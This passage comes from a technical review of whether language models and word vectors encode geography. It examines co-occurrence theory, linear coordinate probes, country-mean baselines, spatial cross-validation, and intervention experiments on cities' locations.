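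Slow waves still lead among the geographic components when the decay is this gradual, but their eigenvalues are smaller, so components for other topics may rank above them. The type of text matters too. *Onomastics 2.0* (2013) measured how similar cities were in the names they occurred with, and found a strong correlation between this similarity and distance on Wikipedia but none on Twitter. The Wikipedia correlation is stronger than it would be for individual pairs of cities, because the analysis averaged the distances of many pairs with similar scores.

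Evidence also suggests that co-occurrence depends on more than distance. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work on news articles in which places were more likely to appear together if one contained the other, like California and Los Angeles, or if they had the same administrative rank. Their own 100 cities are all in one country, so their data cannot show whether joint mentions drop at a national border.

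### The map of the United States

To test the theory on geography, Karkada and colleagues used the 48 contiguous US states. States do not form a regular grid, so the formulas for waves do not apply exactly. The researchers instead constructed a table in which each entry depends only on the distance between the centres of two states, and computed its eigenvectors numerically:

M*ᵢⱼ = 10 exp(−dᵢⱼ/20)

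The distance d is in degrees, adjusted for the narrowing of longitude degrees away from the equator. The 10 and the 20 were chosen by eye, and the patterns reportedly barely depend on them. The 10 is above the highest value a real M* can have, but it only rescales the eigenvalues.

They then compared the leading patterns with the principal components of three trained systems. The first was a set of word vectors computed from 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The second was EmbeddingGemma, a Google model that turns a piece of text into a single vector, and the third was the language model Gemma 2 2B. Both Gemma models received the phrase "The location of the US state x", with each state's name in place of x. In all three systems, the leading components varied slowly across the country, in broad agreement with the distance-only model.

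The paper shows the agreement visually but does not measure how close it is. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers left out the largest component because it separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest. Geography was therefore not the largest source of variation in the language model, even with a prompt that mentioned location. Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for a place's coordinates hardly affected their probes' accuracy, but a prompt could still affect which components are largest. Repeating the comparison with the names alone would show whether it does.

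The same effect appears in population genetics, because in many species, populations that live near each other have similar gene frequencies. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) explains that this pattern alone produces periodic shapes in maps of principal components, which can obscure the traces of particular migrations. Slow waves therefore indicate that similarity fades with distance, whatever the reason. Finding them in both word vectors and Gemma is consistent with a common origin in co-occurrence, but proving it would require changing the co-occurrences in a language model's training text and checking whether the waves change with them.

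### Months without other months

An experiment with the months of the year suggests that a model may not need sentences that mention both Bergen and Oslo to learn where Bergen is, contrary to the simplest reading of the theory. In word vectors, the months form a circle in calendar order, because time of year wraps around. Karkada and colleagues took the M* table for 25,000 words of Wikipedia and set every entry for a pair of months to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then computed vectors with 1,000 numbers per word from the edited table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the original entries. The researchers left "May" out when computing the components because it is also a common verb.

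The experiment removed the month–month entries from the co-occurrence table, although the paper's introduction describes it as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. The co-occurrences between months and other words therefore remained, and these restore the circle. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. When the researchers reduced the table to the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again without month–month entries, the months still came out in order. They did not when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. As more seasonal words were added, the reconstruction error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number.

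To explain this, the researchers assume that every seasonal word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ and becomes less common away from it:

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

The function g is highest at 0 and falls off symmetrically on either side. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K depends only on the interval between the two words' favourite times. The symmetry that the theory first assumed now follows from a shared cause, and it covers every seasonal word as well as the months.

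The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the month–month entries changes only 12 × 12 = 144 cells, none by more than 2, so it shifts any eigenvalue by at most 24, whatever the vocabulary size. With enough seasonal words, the leading patterns therefore hardly change. This result depends on compressing the table into short vectors, which keep only the patterns that many words share. Vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the zeros in the deleted cells.

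### Words that carry location

The researchers suggest that a similar argument applies to geography, with location in place of the season. "Fjord" and "monsoon" would each be most common in text about certain parts of the world, and places would get their positions from thousands of such words. They did not repeat the deletion experiment with places. A direct test would be to set every place–place entry to 0 and check whether a probe can still recover the map.

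*Geospatial analysis of toponyms in geotagged social media posts* (2024) provides some indirect support. It found that a place's name is most common in tweets sent from a core area around the place, and that outside this area its frequency falls slowly with distance. This resembles the function g, although it concerns where people write rather than what they write about.

Barenholtz looked for ordinary words that are associated with location. For each of 15,923 frequent words, excluding a list of country names and other geographic terms, he measured how similar its GloVe vector was to the vector of every place, then correlated that similarity with the places' coordinates. The strongest correlations were about 0.45. Places further east had vectors more similar to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", places further west to those of "ucla" and "purdue", and places further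 south to that of "dengue". He picked the most extreme words from the whole vocabulary, so the list illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

These examples partly fit the collective explanation, since many words carry some information about location. But British spelling marks a group of countries, including Britain, India and Australia, rather than fading gradually from a centre on the map. It predicts longitude because American places are further west. A probe can combine many such markers to estimate a location even if none of them varies smoothly.

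### Where the theory stops

The theorems apply to words at regular intervals, such as months and years. Places are unevenly scattered, so for them the theory offers numerical results and the expectation that slowly varying patterns will still come first. The theory also gives each word one vector, whereas most names on Gurnee and Tegmark's world list contain several tokens. It can explain the vector for "Bergen", but not how a language model identifies the place that "Iowa's Dallas County" refers to.

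The simplest version of the mathematics also assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia about half of them are negative. Under a weaker form of the assumption that allows for this, the theory still predicts the wavelengths and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute size.

Another complication is that words differ in many ways besides location. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a noun is plural. Karkada and colleagues combine the two models and show that the waves still appear in their own components if the attributes and the season affect co-occurrence independently. Independence is less plausible for geography, because language, climate and wealth all vary with location.

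The proofs concern word vectors, and the evidence for language models is that their components look similar. A theory of fixed vectors cannot account for context. When Gemma 2 2B receives only the word "May", its activation lies away from the circle of months in every layer. After the words "The month of the year is", the activation for "May" moves towards its place on the circle through the layers. A language model could presumably use context in the same way to separate Paris in Texas from Paris in France, but Karkada and colleagues leave explaining such effects to future work.

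### A smooth map or a list of regions

If M* depended only on whether two towns were in the same country, word statistics would sort places only into groups, such as countries that share a language and a currency. Every pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue would have the same value for all the towns in a country, so a probe would put them all at the same point.

If M* instead decreases with distance, the patterns change gradually both within countries and across their borders. Bergen's value differs slightly from Oslo's, and towns on either side of the Norwegian–Swedish border have nearly the same value. Since co-occurrence alone can produce a smooth map, a smooth decoded map does not by itself show that a model has anything more than word statistics.

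Real text probably contains both kinds of structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the theory to categories arranged in a tree, where two words co-occur less often the more branches separate them, and longer vectors capture finer structure. Places also form such a tree, since towns lie in provinces, provinces in countries and countries in continents.

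Short vectors give a blurred map in either case. A wave that repeats every 40,000 kilometres easily separates Europe from America, but it changes by less than 2% of its maximum height between two towns 100 kilometres apart. Locating towns within a country requires shorter waves, which have smaller eigenvalues, so compression removes them first.

Researchers should be able to measure how much distance and country each contribute. They could take pairs of towns that are equally far apart, some in the same country and some on opposite sides of a border, and compare their M* values in a large body of text. Similar values would mean that M* depends mostly on distance, while a sharp drop at the border would mean that it depends more on country.

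## Knowing the country or knowing the position

If a model's activations encoded only which country each place is in, a linear probe could still draw a recognizable world map from them, because the probe would learn where the countries are from the training places. On Gurnee and Tegmark's world list, a predictor given only each place's true country has a higher R² than the probes on all three Llama 2 models. Llama-2-7B's activations do contain information about where places lie within their countries, but the usual probe misses most of it.

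### A list of countries or a map

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility themselves. They expected Llama 2 to have a nearly independent feature for each country, meaning a direction in the activations along which Norwegian places, for example, have a high value and all other places have a value near zero. If f(Norway) stands for that direction, a probe could predict latitude with the weights

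w = 65 f(Norway) + 21 f(India) − 25 f(Australia) + …

The activation for a Norwegian place contains f(Norway) and none of the other country directions. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the prediction is w·f(Norway) = 65, so the probe puts every Norwegian place at 65° north, around the middle of the country. The numbers 65, 21 and −25 come from the coordinates in the training set. The model would contain no information that Norway is closer to Sweden than to Fiji. Garg's spelling baseline measures another version of the same problem, in which a probe assembles coordinates from clues in a name's spelling.

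At the other extreme, the activations could contain latitude and longitude, and the probe would only have to rescale them. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture something in between, that models have a mesh of reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and cities, and represent each place as a combination of the nearest points at each scale.

### Why the country is almost enough

A small example shows how a predictor can get a high R² from countries alone. Suppose three countries have three towns each, at these latitudes:

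| Country | Latitudes of its towns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 60, 68 | 60 |
| B | 12, 20, 28 | 20 |
| C | −28, −20, −12 | −20 |

The average of all nine towns is 20. Their squared distances from that average add up to 9,984, which splits into two parts:

Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² = Σ(ȳ꜀ − ȳ)² + Σ(yᵢ − ȳ꜀)²

9,984 = 9,600 + 384

Here yᵢ is a town's latitude, ȳ is the average latitude of all nine towns, ȳ꜀ is the average for the town's country, and each sum runs over all nine towns. The 9,600 comes from differences between countries and the 384 from differences within them. The between-country share of the variance is therefore 9,600/9,984, or about 0.96.

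The country-mean oracle predicts 60, 20 or −20 for every town. Its squared errors add up to 384, so its R² is 1 − 384/9,984, which is also 0.96. In practice the two figures can differ slightly, because the oracle uses each country's average over the training places, which may differ from its average over the test places. Even with this high R², the oracle misses six of the nine towns by 8 degrees, or about 890 kilometres.

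The next table compares the oracle with two other predictors. The within-country correlation is the correlation between predicted and true latitudes after subtracting each country's average from both.

| Predictor | R² | Within-country correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Country-mean oracle | 0.96 | 0 |
| Correct country averages, but north and south reversed within each country | 0.85 | −1 |
| Correct layout within each country, but everything 15 degrees too far north | 0.80 | 1 |

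The predictor that turns every country upside down has a higher R² than the one that gets the layout of every country right. R² alone is therefore a poor way to tell whether a probe recovers anything beyond country membership.

### Order within countries

The world list closely resembles the example. Barenholtz calculated that differences between countries account for 0.96 of the variance in latitude and 0.97 in longitude, and the oracle's R² values are the same to two decimals. Llama-2-7B has an R² of 0.88 on both coordinates, so its squared errors are three to four times the oracle's. The oracle also orders places within continents better. Its predictions there correlate with true latitude and longitude at 0.92 and 0.82, compared with 0.80 and 0.50 for Llama's.

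Within countries, the oracle has no information, and all the probes do poorly:

| Input to the probe | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, average of token embeddings | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Llama's correlation of 0.35 means its predictions can account for about 12% of the variance in latitude within countries. For the places that have Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors, those vectors reach correlations of 0.25 and 0.11, close to Pythia's 0.21 and 0.13 and below Llama's 0.36 and 0.24.

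Barenholtz then replaced each of Llama's predictions with the average prediction for all test places in the same country. This discards all information about position within countries, yet it raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. He concludes that the language models' advantage over static vectors comes mostly from putting places in the right country.

The change in R² also indicates where Llama's errors come from. For latitude, the squared error is 0.12 of the total variance before averaging and 0.07 after. Of that 0.07, 0.04 is the real spread of places within countries, which a single prediction per country cannot capture, and 0.03 comes from countries whose average prediction is wrong. Averaging does not change that 0.03, so the other 0.09 of the original error must come from predictions that are wrong relative to their country's average.

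Errors within countries therefore lower the probe's score by 0.09, whereas predicting a single point for each country would lower it by only 0.04. Together with the correlation of 0.35, these rounded figures imply that Llama's predictions for a country are scattered about one and a half times as widely as the places themselves. Some of the scatter probably comes from large mistakes, such as putting Paris, Texas, in France. A few such mistakes can greatly lower the within-country correlation even if the probe orders most places correctly. The median error in kilometres is less sensitive to them, but Barenholtz does not report it for the oracle.

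### Subtracting what static vectors predict

Another way to find out what a probe relies on is to remove some information from the activations and fit the probe again. Barenholtz first removed whatever static word vectors could predict. With S as the table of static vectors and A as the table of activations, he fitted a ridge regression that predicts A from S on the training places. This splits the activations into two parts:

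A = SB + (A − SB)

B holds the regression weights, SB is the part of the activations that the static vectors predict, and A − SB is the remainder. The predicted part accounts for at most a third of the variance in the activations. Removing it lowers R² for Llama from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the coordinate and the choice of static vectors, and for Pythia from 0.76 and 0.79 to between 0.20 and 0.29.

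Two controls show that this drop depends on what the static vectors contain. Barenholtz removed random directions with the same total variance, to check whether losing that much of the activations would lower accuracy regardless of the directions removed. He also repeated the regression with the static vectors assigned to the wrong places, to check whether the procedure itself lowers accuracy. Both controls left the probe's accuracy almost unchanged.

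The size of the drop, however, follows from results that Barenholtz reports elsewhere in the paper. With ordinary least squares, the remainder is uncorrelated with the static vectors on the training places, so the scores add up:

R²(S and A together) = R²(S) + R²(A − SB)

A joint probe on GloVe vectors and Llama's activations scores 0.88, the same as a probe on the activations alone. The static vectors alone score between 0.47 and about 0.59, which leaves 0.29 to 0.41 for the remainder. The measured remainder is almost the same, at 0.27 to 0.39. The subtraction therefore adds little to the finding that the activations already include the location information in the static vectors.

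A large drop in R² isn't evidence against a map either. Even if a model's activations contained exact coordinates and nothing else, removing what the static vectors predict would lower the probe's R² from 1 to between 0.41 and 0.53.

### Subtracting the country

Static vectors and activations both encode which country a place is in, so the first subtraction cannot show whether they share anything else. Barenholtz therefore removed everything that a place's country predicts about its activation. For a Norwegian place, this amounts to subtracting the average activation of all Norwegian training places. The procedure removes a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations. A new probe on what remains has an R² of at most 0.01 in either model.

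This result is not strong evidence that the probe had only found countries, because a perfect map would give nearly the same result. In the example with nine towns, suppose the activations contain each town's exact latitude. After the subtraction, the towns in every country have the values −8, 0 and 8. A probe can no longer tell the countries apart, and its best possible R² is 384/9,984, or 0.04. The same limit applies to latitude on the world list, where only 4% of the variance lies within countries.

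The within-country correlation is more informative here. It would be 0 if the model's activations encoded only each place's country and 1 if they encoded its exact position. The table gives this correlation for latitude, then longitude.

| What Barenholtz removed before fitting the probe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
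| Country and random directions | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
| Country and static structure | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.39 |

Removing country membership from the activations made the probe much better at ordering places within countries. For the last row, Barenholtz removed country membership from the static vectors too, then removed whatever those vectors could predict about the remaining activations. The random directions removed for the row above contain the same amount of variance. Removing what the static vectors predicted lowered the correlations significantly more than removing random directions did, but most of the within-country order remained.

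The subtraction shifts all of a country's activations by the same amount, which doesn't change a given probe's within-country correlation. The improvement from 0.35 to 0.55 therefore comes entirely from the new probe's weights. Those weights would produce the same correlation on the original activations, so Llama's activations already contained the information about where places are within a country.

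The original probe obscured the information because it had to use one set of weights for both the country's average latitude and the town's position within the country. Suppose the three countries in the example each have many towns, keeping the same averages and spread, and the activations contain only two numbers for each town. One is the average latitude of the town's country, with random errors of about 10 degrees because the model does not always recognize the country clearly. The other is the town's exact position relative to that average.

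The best linear probe gives the blurred number a weight of 0.91, since this is its only information about the country, and the exact number a weight of 1. Its R² is 0.92, but the blur also scatters the predictions within each country, so the within-country correlation is just 0.58. Replacing the predictions with country averages removes the scatter and raises R² to 0.95. Subtracting the country averages from the activations instead leaves only noise in the blurred number. A new probe gives that number no weight, and the within-country correlation rises to 1.

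This imaginary model encodes exactly where every town lies within its country, yet its probe behaves much as Llama's does. Barenholtz's averaging result is therefore compatible with a model that encodes detailed positions within countries. His statement that every representation orders places poorly within groups holds for the original probe but understates how much information the activations contain.

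An improvement would barely raise R² in any case, because only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. A within-country correlation of 0.55 can explain about 30% of that 4%, or about 0.01 of the total variance. The R² of 0.01 after removing the country is therefore about what one would expect from a probe with that correlation.

The result favours the trained model because a list of countries could not produce it and averaged word vectors account for only part of it. But Barenholtz does not report fitting a new probe to the static vectors after the same subtraction. GloVe's 0.06 comes from a probe with the same two tasks, so static vectors may also contain more within-country information than that figure suggests. Entity vectors would be a harder test, since the original probe already gives them a correlation of 0.25 for latitude.

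Gurnee and Tegmark's separate list of places in the United States gives similar evidence. A probe trained on that list has no countries to tell apart, yet its R² for Llama-2-7B is 0.80. The letters in the names and knowledge of which state a place is in explain some of this score. The probe could map the United States from information about states, just as it could map the world from information about countries, so the high score leaves open whether the model represents a place's position or only its state.

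### Leaving out a country

To test the country-list explanation, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training set and then predicted the locations of places in that country. If Llama 2 had only unrelated country features, the missing country's feature would not appear in the training data, and the probe would give it no weight. The probe would then put all of that country's places near the average location of the training places.

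Proximity error is the share of predicted points that lie closer to a place than its own prediction does, and chance is 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The smaller models had similar errors of 0.170 and 0.156. Leaving out American states raised Llama-2-70B's error from 0.121 to 0.188.

In plots of the predictions, the missing countries tended to appear in the right direction from the centre of the map, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the model has its own coordinate system and that the probe memorizes how to convert it to latitude and longitude. They point to a similar pattern in probes trained on a few principal components. As they added components, the predictions' rank order improved much faster than R², so the probe could sort places from north to south before it could predict their latitudes accurately.

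They call the experiment weak evidence, because features for groups of countries could produce the same result. If the activations for Norwegian, Swedish and Danish places share a "Scandinavian" feature, a probe trained without Norway will still put it in northern Europe. The experiment does count against the idea that the activations encode only a list of completely unrelated countries, because such a list would give the probe no clue to the direction of a missing one.

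Proximity error makes it hard to judge how far off the predictions are. *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026) reports errors in kilometres for a comparable test, which predicts the locations of farms from vectors that summarize satellite data, leaving out one country at a time. With AlphaEarth vectors, the average error for the United Kingdom was 157 to 189 kilometres. With two versions of TESSERA vectors, errors for the United Kingdom and Ireland ranged from 435 to 700 kilometres. Similar figures for Llama would show whether the probe places a left-out country next to its neighbours or only on the right side of the world.

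### Leaving out a continent

Barenholtz repeated the test with whole continents. For each of the five main continents, he fitted probes to places on the other four and predicted the coordinates of places on that continent. He then calculated a single R² from all the predictions. The table gives the median errors in degrees of latitude, then longitude.

| Continent left out | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
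|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 17.5 / 25.8 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 18.9 / 142.3 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 9.0 / 63.2 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 39.7 / 26.0 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 45.4 / 181.0 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| R² for all five | −0.52 / −0.89 | −0.31 / −0.74 | −0.22 / −0.64 |

With a random split, Llama's median errors are only 3 and 8 degrees. When continents are left out, R² is negative for every input Barenholtz tested, including the entity vectors (−0.03 and −0.68).

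A probe with no information can also get a negative R² here, because R² compares its predictions with the average of all five continents, while the probe is trained without the continent it has to predict. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes this problem. Leaving out high values lowers the training average and leaving out low values raises it, so models that predict close to that average shift away from the values left out. With random features and labels, a logistic regression averaged 0.23 on a measure where guessing should give 0.5.

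The effect is much larger for continents, because each contains many places in one part of the map. If a continent contains a share p of all places, leaving it out multiplies its distance from the training average by 1/(1 − p). The Americas contain 31% of the places in this test, so the distance grows by a factor of 1.44 and the squared error by a factor of 2.07.

A probe that always predicted the training average would have an R² of about −0.3 for latitude and −0.7 for longitude, by a rough calculation from Barenholtz's counts and round figures for each continent's typical position. Llama's scores are slightly better than this, and GloVe's are worse. With the Americas left out, the training average is roughly 57° east, which is 147 degrees from a typical place in the Americas at 90° west. The probes' median longitude errors for the Americas range from 142 to 153 degrees, so the probes do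 about as well there as always predicting the average would.

Llama's failure on continents is compatible with its partial success on countries. When Norway is missing from the training set, Sweden and Denmark are still there, and they share many of its associations and have similar coordinates. The probe has to extrapolate when the Americas are missing, because the training set then has no neighbouring countries on the same landmass and almost no longitudes as far west.

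The two measures also treat errors differently. A prediction 1,500 kilometres off in the middle of an ocean may have a low proximity error because few other predictions fall nearby, while R² counts the full squared distance. Gurnee and Tegmark averaged their results over countries, so Luxembourg counts as much as the United States. The continent test counts each place equally, and most of the places are in the Americas, Europe and Asia. Model size does not explain the difference, because Llama-2-7B did almost as well as the largest model when Gurnee and Tegmark left out countries.

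The continent test is evidence that a probe cannot learn one conversion from Llama-2-7B's activations to coordinates in the Old World and apply it to the Americas. Such a conversion may still exist. The probe has 4,096 weights for each coordinate, and many features, such as those for particular languages, could predict longitude on four continents but not on the fifth. Ridge regression cannot distinguish these features from ones that would also work in the Americas.

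### Why random splits flatter spatial predictors

With a random split, most test places have training places nearby, so a predictor can succeed by using what neighbours have in common. Researchers who map forests, soils and wildlife have studied this problem for years. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, trained a model to predict the mass of trees in central Africa from satellite images and data on climate and terrain. The model's R² was 0.53 on randomly chosen test areas, but only 0.14 when they held out whole regions for testing.

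They then removed all training areas within a certain distance of each test area and gradually increased that distance. At about 50 kilometres, R² fell to around 0.15, and beyond 100 kilometres it was practically zero. A model given only the coordinates of each area did just as well as the one given satellite and climate data. Evidently the original model had used those data mainly to identify which part of the forest an area was in, and then predicted a value typical of that part.

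Ploton and colleagues also reversed the task, making it very similar to a coordinate probe. They used the same satellite and environmental data to predict each area's coordinates, with a typical error of about 25 kilometres. The combination of rainfall, temperature and forest colour is distinctive enough to identify a neighbourhood, even though none of them measures position. Likewise, a probe could use a place's associations with the krone, fjords and Norwegian surnames to identify its part of the world, if it was trained on other places there.

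The size of the advantage from a random split varies. *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation* (Pohjankukka, Pahikkala and colleagues, 2017) found that ordinary cross-validation on three real data sets gave estimates up to 40% more optimistic than a version that keeps training and test points apart. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found a much smaller effect in language model probes that predicted the probabilities of the hidden states behind sequences of symbols. Their median R² was 0.986 with a random split, 0.970 when trained on one continuous stretch of a sequence and tested on the rest, and 0.976 when tested on a different sequence.

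A continuous stretch of such a sequence usually passes through most of the possible states, so the training data still covers nearly the whole pattern. But leaving out the Americas removes a part of the map that nothing else in the training set covers. A low score in that test could therefore reflect the difficulty of extrapolating or a lack of geographic structure.

Spatial splits can also be too harsh, as *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) warns. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) argues that the split should match how the predictions will be used. If training points are spread randomly over the area to be mapped, a random split gives a fair estimate of the map's accuracy. If the model has to make predictions for a distant region, the test places should be as far from the training places as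 that region is. Most cases lie between these extremes, and the paper recommends choosing splits that reproduce the actual distances between the training points and the places to be predicted.

By this standard, a random split correctly measures how well a probe locates more places from the same list, but it is poorly suited to testing whether the geometry comes from the model or from the training coordinates. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* uses the same random split, so the higher scores it reports for larger models could come from better recognition of countries and regions.

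Ploton and colleagues' method could connect the country and continent tests. Researchers could remove all training places within 200 kilometres of a test place, then within 500, 1,000 and 2,000, and plot the error at each distance for Llama, static vectors and a constant prediction of the training average. Llama's error would rise quickly towards that of the constant prediction if its predictions relied on nearby training places, and much more slowly if its activations contained a usable map. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Barenholtz reports errors by distance from the training places.

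### Moving the countries

A more direct control is a version of the country shuffle suggested earlier, in which countries swap positions but the places within each country keep their relative positions. If Norway swapped with Kenya, for example, every Norwegian town would get its old latitude minus Norway's average plus Kenya's, and likewise for longitude. Bergen would still be south-west of Tromsø, but both would have coordinates in or around East Africa. The researcher would then fit a new probe to the same activations and repeat the procedure with many random rearrangements.

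If the model had only unrelated country features, the probe would learn a false map, with countries' positions swapped, about as easily as the real one, since both require one arbitrary position per country. If the activations reflected the real arrangement of countries, the false map would be harder to learn. The difference in R² would measure how much of the arrangement comes from the activations rather than the probe's training coordinates. Countries should swap positions only with others that have a similar number of places on the list, because moving the United States to the position of a tiny country would change the spread of the coordinates as well as their arrangement.

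A probe with 4,096 weights per coordinate might learn both the true map and the false one well if countries are easy to recognize. Limiting the probe to a few dozen principal components would make the comparison more sensitive, because it could no longer learn an arbitrary position for every country. Static vectors such as GloVe would need the same test. Karkada and colleagues showed that co-occurrence alone can produce a smooth map, so R² would probably be lower on the false map for GloVe too. The test would be whether it drops more for Llama.

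No published probe study appears to have run this control, but the design exists in finance. *Trust and Lottery-Related Anomalies* (2026) links anomalies in stock returns to the level of social trust in the region where a firm has its headquarters. To check the link, it runs two tests 5,000 times each. One randomly reassigns individual firms to regions. The other keeps each region's firms together and gives them all the trust data of a different region.

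Researchers could also rearrange countries only within their own continents. A probe that used continents and a list of countries would do about equally well on the real and rearranged maps, but one that used the actual layout of Europe or Africa would do better on the real map. This version avoids the extrapolation problem of the continent test because every country and every part of the map stays in the training set.

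## Whether models use the coordinates that probes decode

A language model can hold information that has no effect on what it writes. Suppose a programmer appended a place's true latitude to every activation in Llama-2-7B, and no later layer read it. A latitude probe would be perfect and would beat every baseline, but the model would write the same text as before. Conversely, static vectors could match a model's probe score even if the model relied on its own location information for every geographic answer. For this reason, Barenholtz says that no baseline on representations can address causal effects.

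A real model shows a similar gap between holding information and using it. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3-8B on pairs of places whose latitudes it could state correctly. A regression on its activations predicted latitude with an R² above 0.8. But when asked whether one place was farther north than the other, the model was right only 56% of the time with the best of ten prompts, against 50% for guessing.

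To find out whether a model uses the coordinates that a probe decodes, researchers have to change the model's activations while it runs and see how the output changes. Such a change is called an intervention, or an ablation if it removes something, for example by setting a neuron to zero. These tests also need controls, because a large enough random edit will disrupt any model, and an edit meant to change a city's coordinates may only change which country the model associates with the city.

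### Space neurons

Each neuron reads the residual stream through its input weights and, when active, adds its output weights back to the stream. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights had high cosine similarity to the coordinate probe's weights. When they projected the places' activations onto the weights of the most similar neurons, the results tracked true location for every type of place. They describe these neurons as fairly predictive probes themselves.

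The search explains part of this, because a neuron chosen for its resemblance to a direction that predicts location will tend to predict location too. Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 neurons, and if their weights were random, the best match to any given direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08. A similarity well above that would mean training had produced the match, but a neuron that responds to Europe or tropical climates could also resemble a coordinate probe.

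In an appendix, Gurnee and Tegmark set two space neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they list the ten contexts where the next-token loss rose most. For the first neuron, the correct token in seven of the ten was a climate code, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna, and the other three concerned temperatures or seasons. The largest increase in loss was 2.1, so the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its previous value.

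For the second neuron, the correct token was "Europe" in five of the ten contexts and "Western" or "Southern" in two more. The largest increase was 2.0. Both neurons therefore affect the model's predictions on geographic text, but the lists do not show their average effect, and a list of the ten contexts where removal does the most harm could be made for any neuron. A neuron that marked European subjects but did not represent longitude could produce the second list. Gurnee and Tegmark report no ablations of country neurons or random neurons for comparison.

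In their better-known intervention, they fixed a "time neuron" at different values while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book was written. This changed the predicted decade, and they compared the effect with that of nine other neurons in the same layer. They report no equivalent experiment in which changing a space neuron changes where the model places a city.

### Pushing cities towards their true locations

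Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, ran an early test on two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They trained probes to predict cities' coordinates, then used the gradient of the probes' error to edit the activations. Each step moved an activation to bring the probe's prediction closer to the city's true location or, with the sign reversed, farther from it.

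In their first experiment, they trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Editing the model's intermediate activations towards the city's true coordinates made the classifier more accurate, and editing them away from those coordinates made it less accurate. Random noise made no difference. They also edited the activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer.

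The classifier's outputs are weak evidence about what GPT-Neo uses, because the residual stream can carry an edit from the middle of the network to the last layer even if no layer in between responds to it. The classifier could then read the edit directly.

The shift from Asia to South America would also occur in a model with only unrelated country features, because the probe's weights would then be a sum of country directions, each multiplied by that country's latitude or longitude. Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires means lowering both coordinates. If the edit subtracts equal amounts of the two sets of weights, each country's feature changes in proportion to −(latitude + longitude). With rough coordinates for the middle of each country, that is +100 for Argentina, +65 for Brazil, −164 for South Korea and −174 for Japan, a geographic pattern that comes entirely from the coordinates used to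 train the probe.

A comparison with random noise does not test this explanation, because random noise is nearly perpendicular to every country direction. It would hardly affect the country features, whereas a change of the same size along the probe's gradient would alter many of them at once.

The second experiment measured GPT-Neo's next-word predictions. Chen and colleagues prompted it with a city and its administrative district, followed by "is located in the country of", and edited the activation at the last token of the name in layer 12. The table shows the changes after 80 steps. Top-5 accuracy is the share of prompts where the correct country is among the model's five most likely next words, and the last column is the model's raw score for the correct country.

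| Direction of the edit | Accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Score for the correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | +0.0018 | +0.0035 | +0.0118 |
| Away from the true location | −0.4959 | −0.6984 | −9.25 |

The improvement is statistically significant but is only about two more correct answers per thousand. Chen and colleagues suggest the model was already close to its best performance, and treat the collapse in the other direction as evidence that it uses the spatial information.

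But one edit may have been much larger than the other. With a linear probe and squared error, the gradient is proportional to the remaining error, so steps towards the target get smaller and steps away from it get larger. If each step changed the error by 5%, 80 steps towards the target would shrink the error to 2% of its original size, while 80 steps away would multiply it by 50. The total edit away from the target would be about 49 times as long as the edit towards it. An edit that large might ruin the answers whatever its direction, and Chen and colleagues report no random edits for this experiment.

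*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, raises a different objection.

The models here were scored against the true answers to geographic questions. The paper argues that models trained only to predict text should not be scored this way.

### Changing the number a model states

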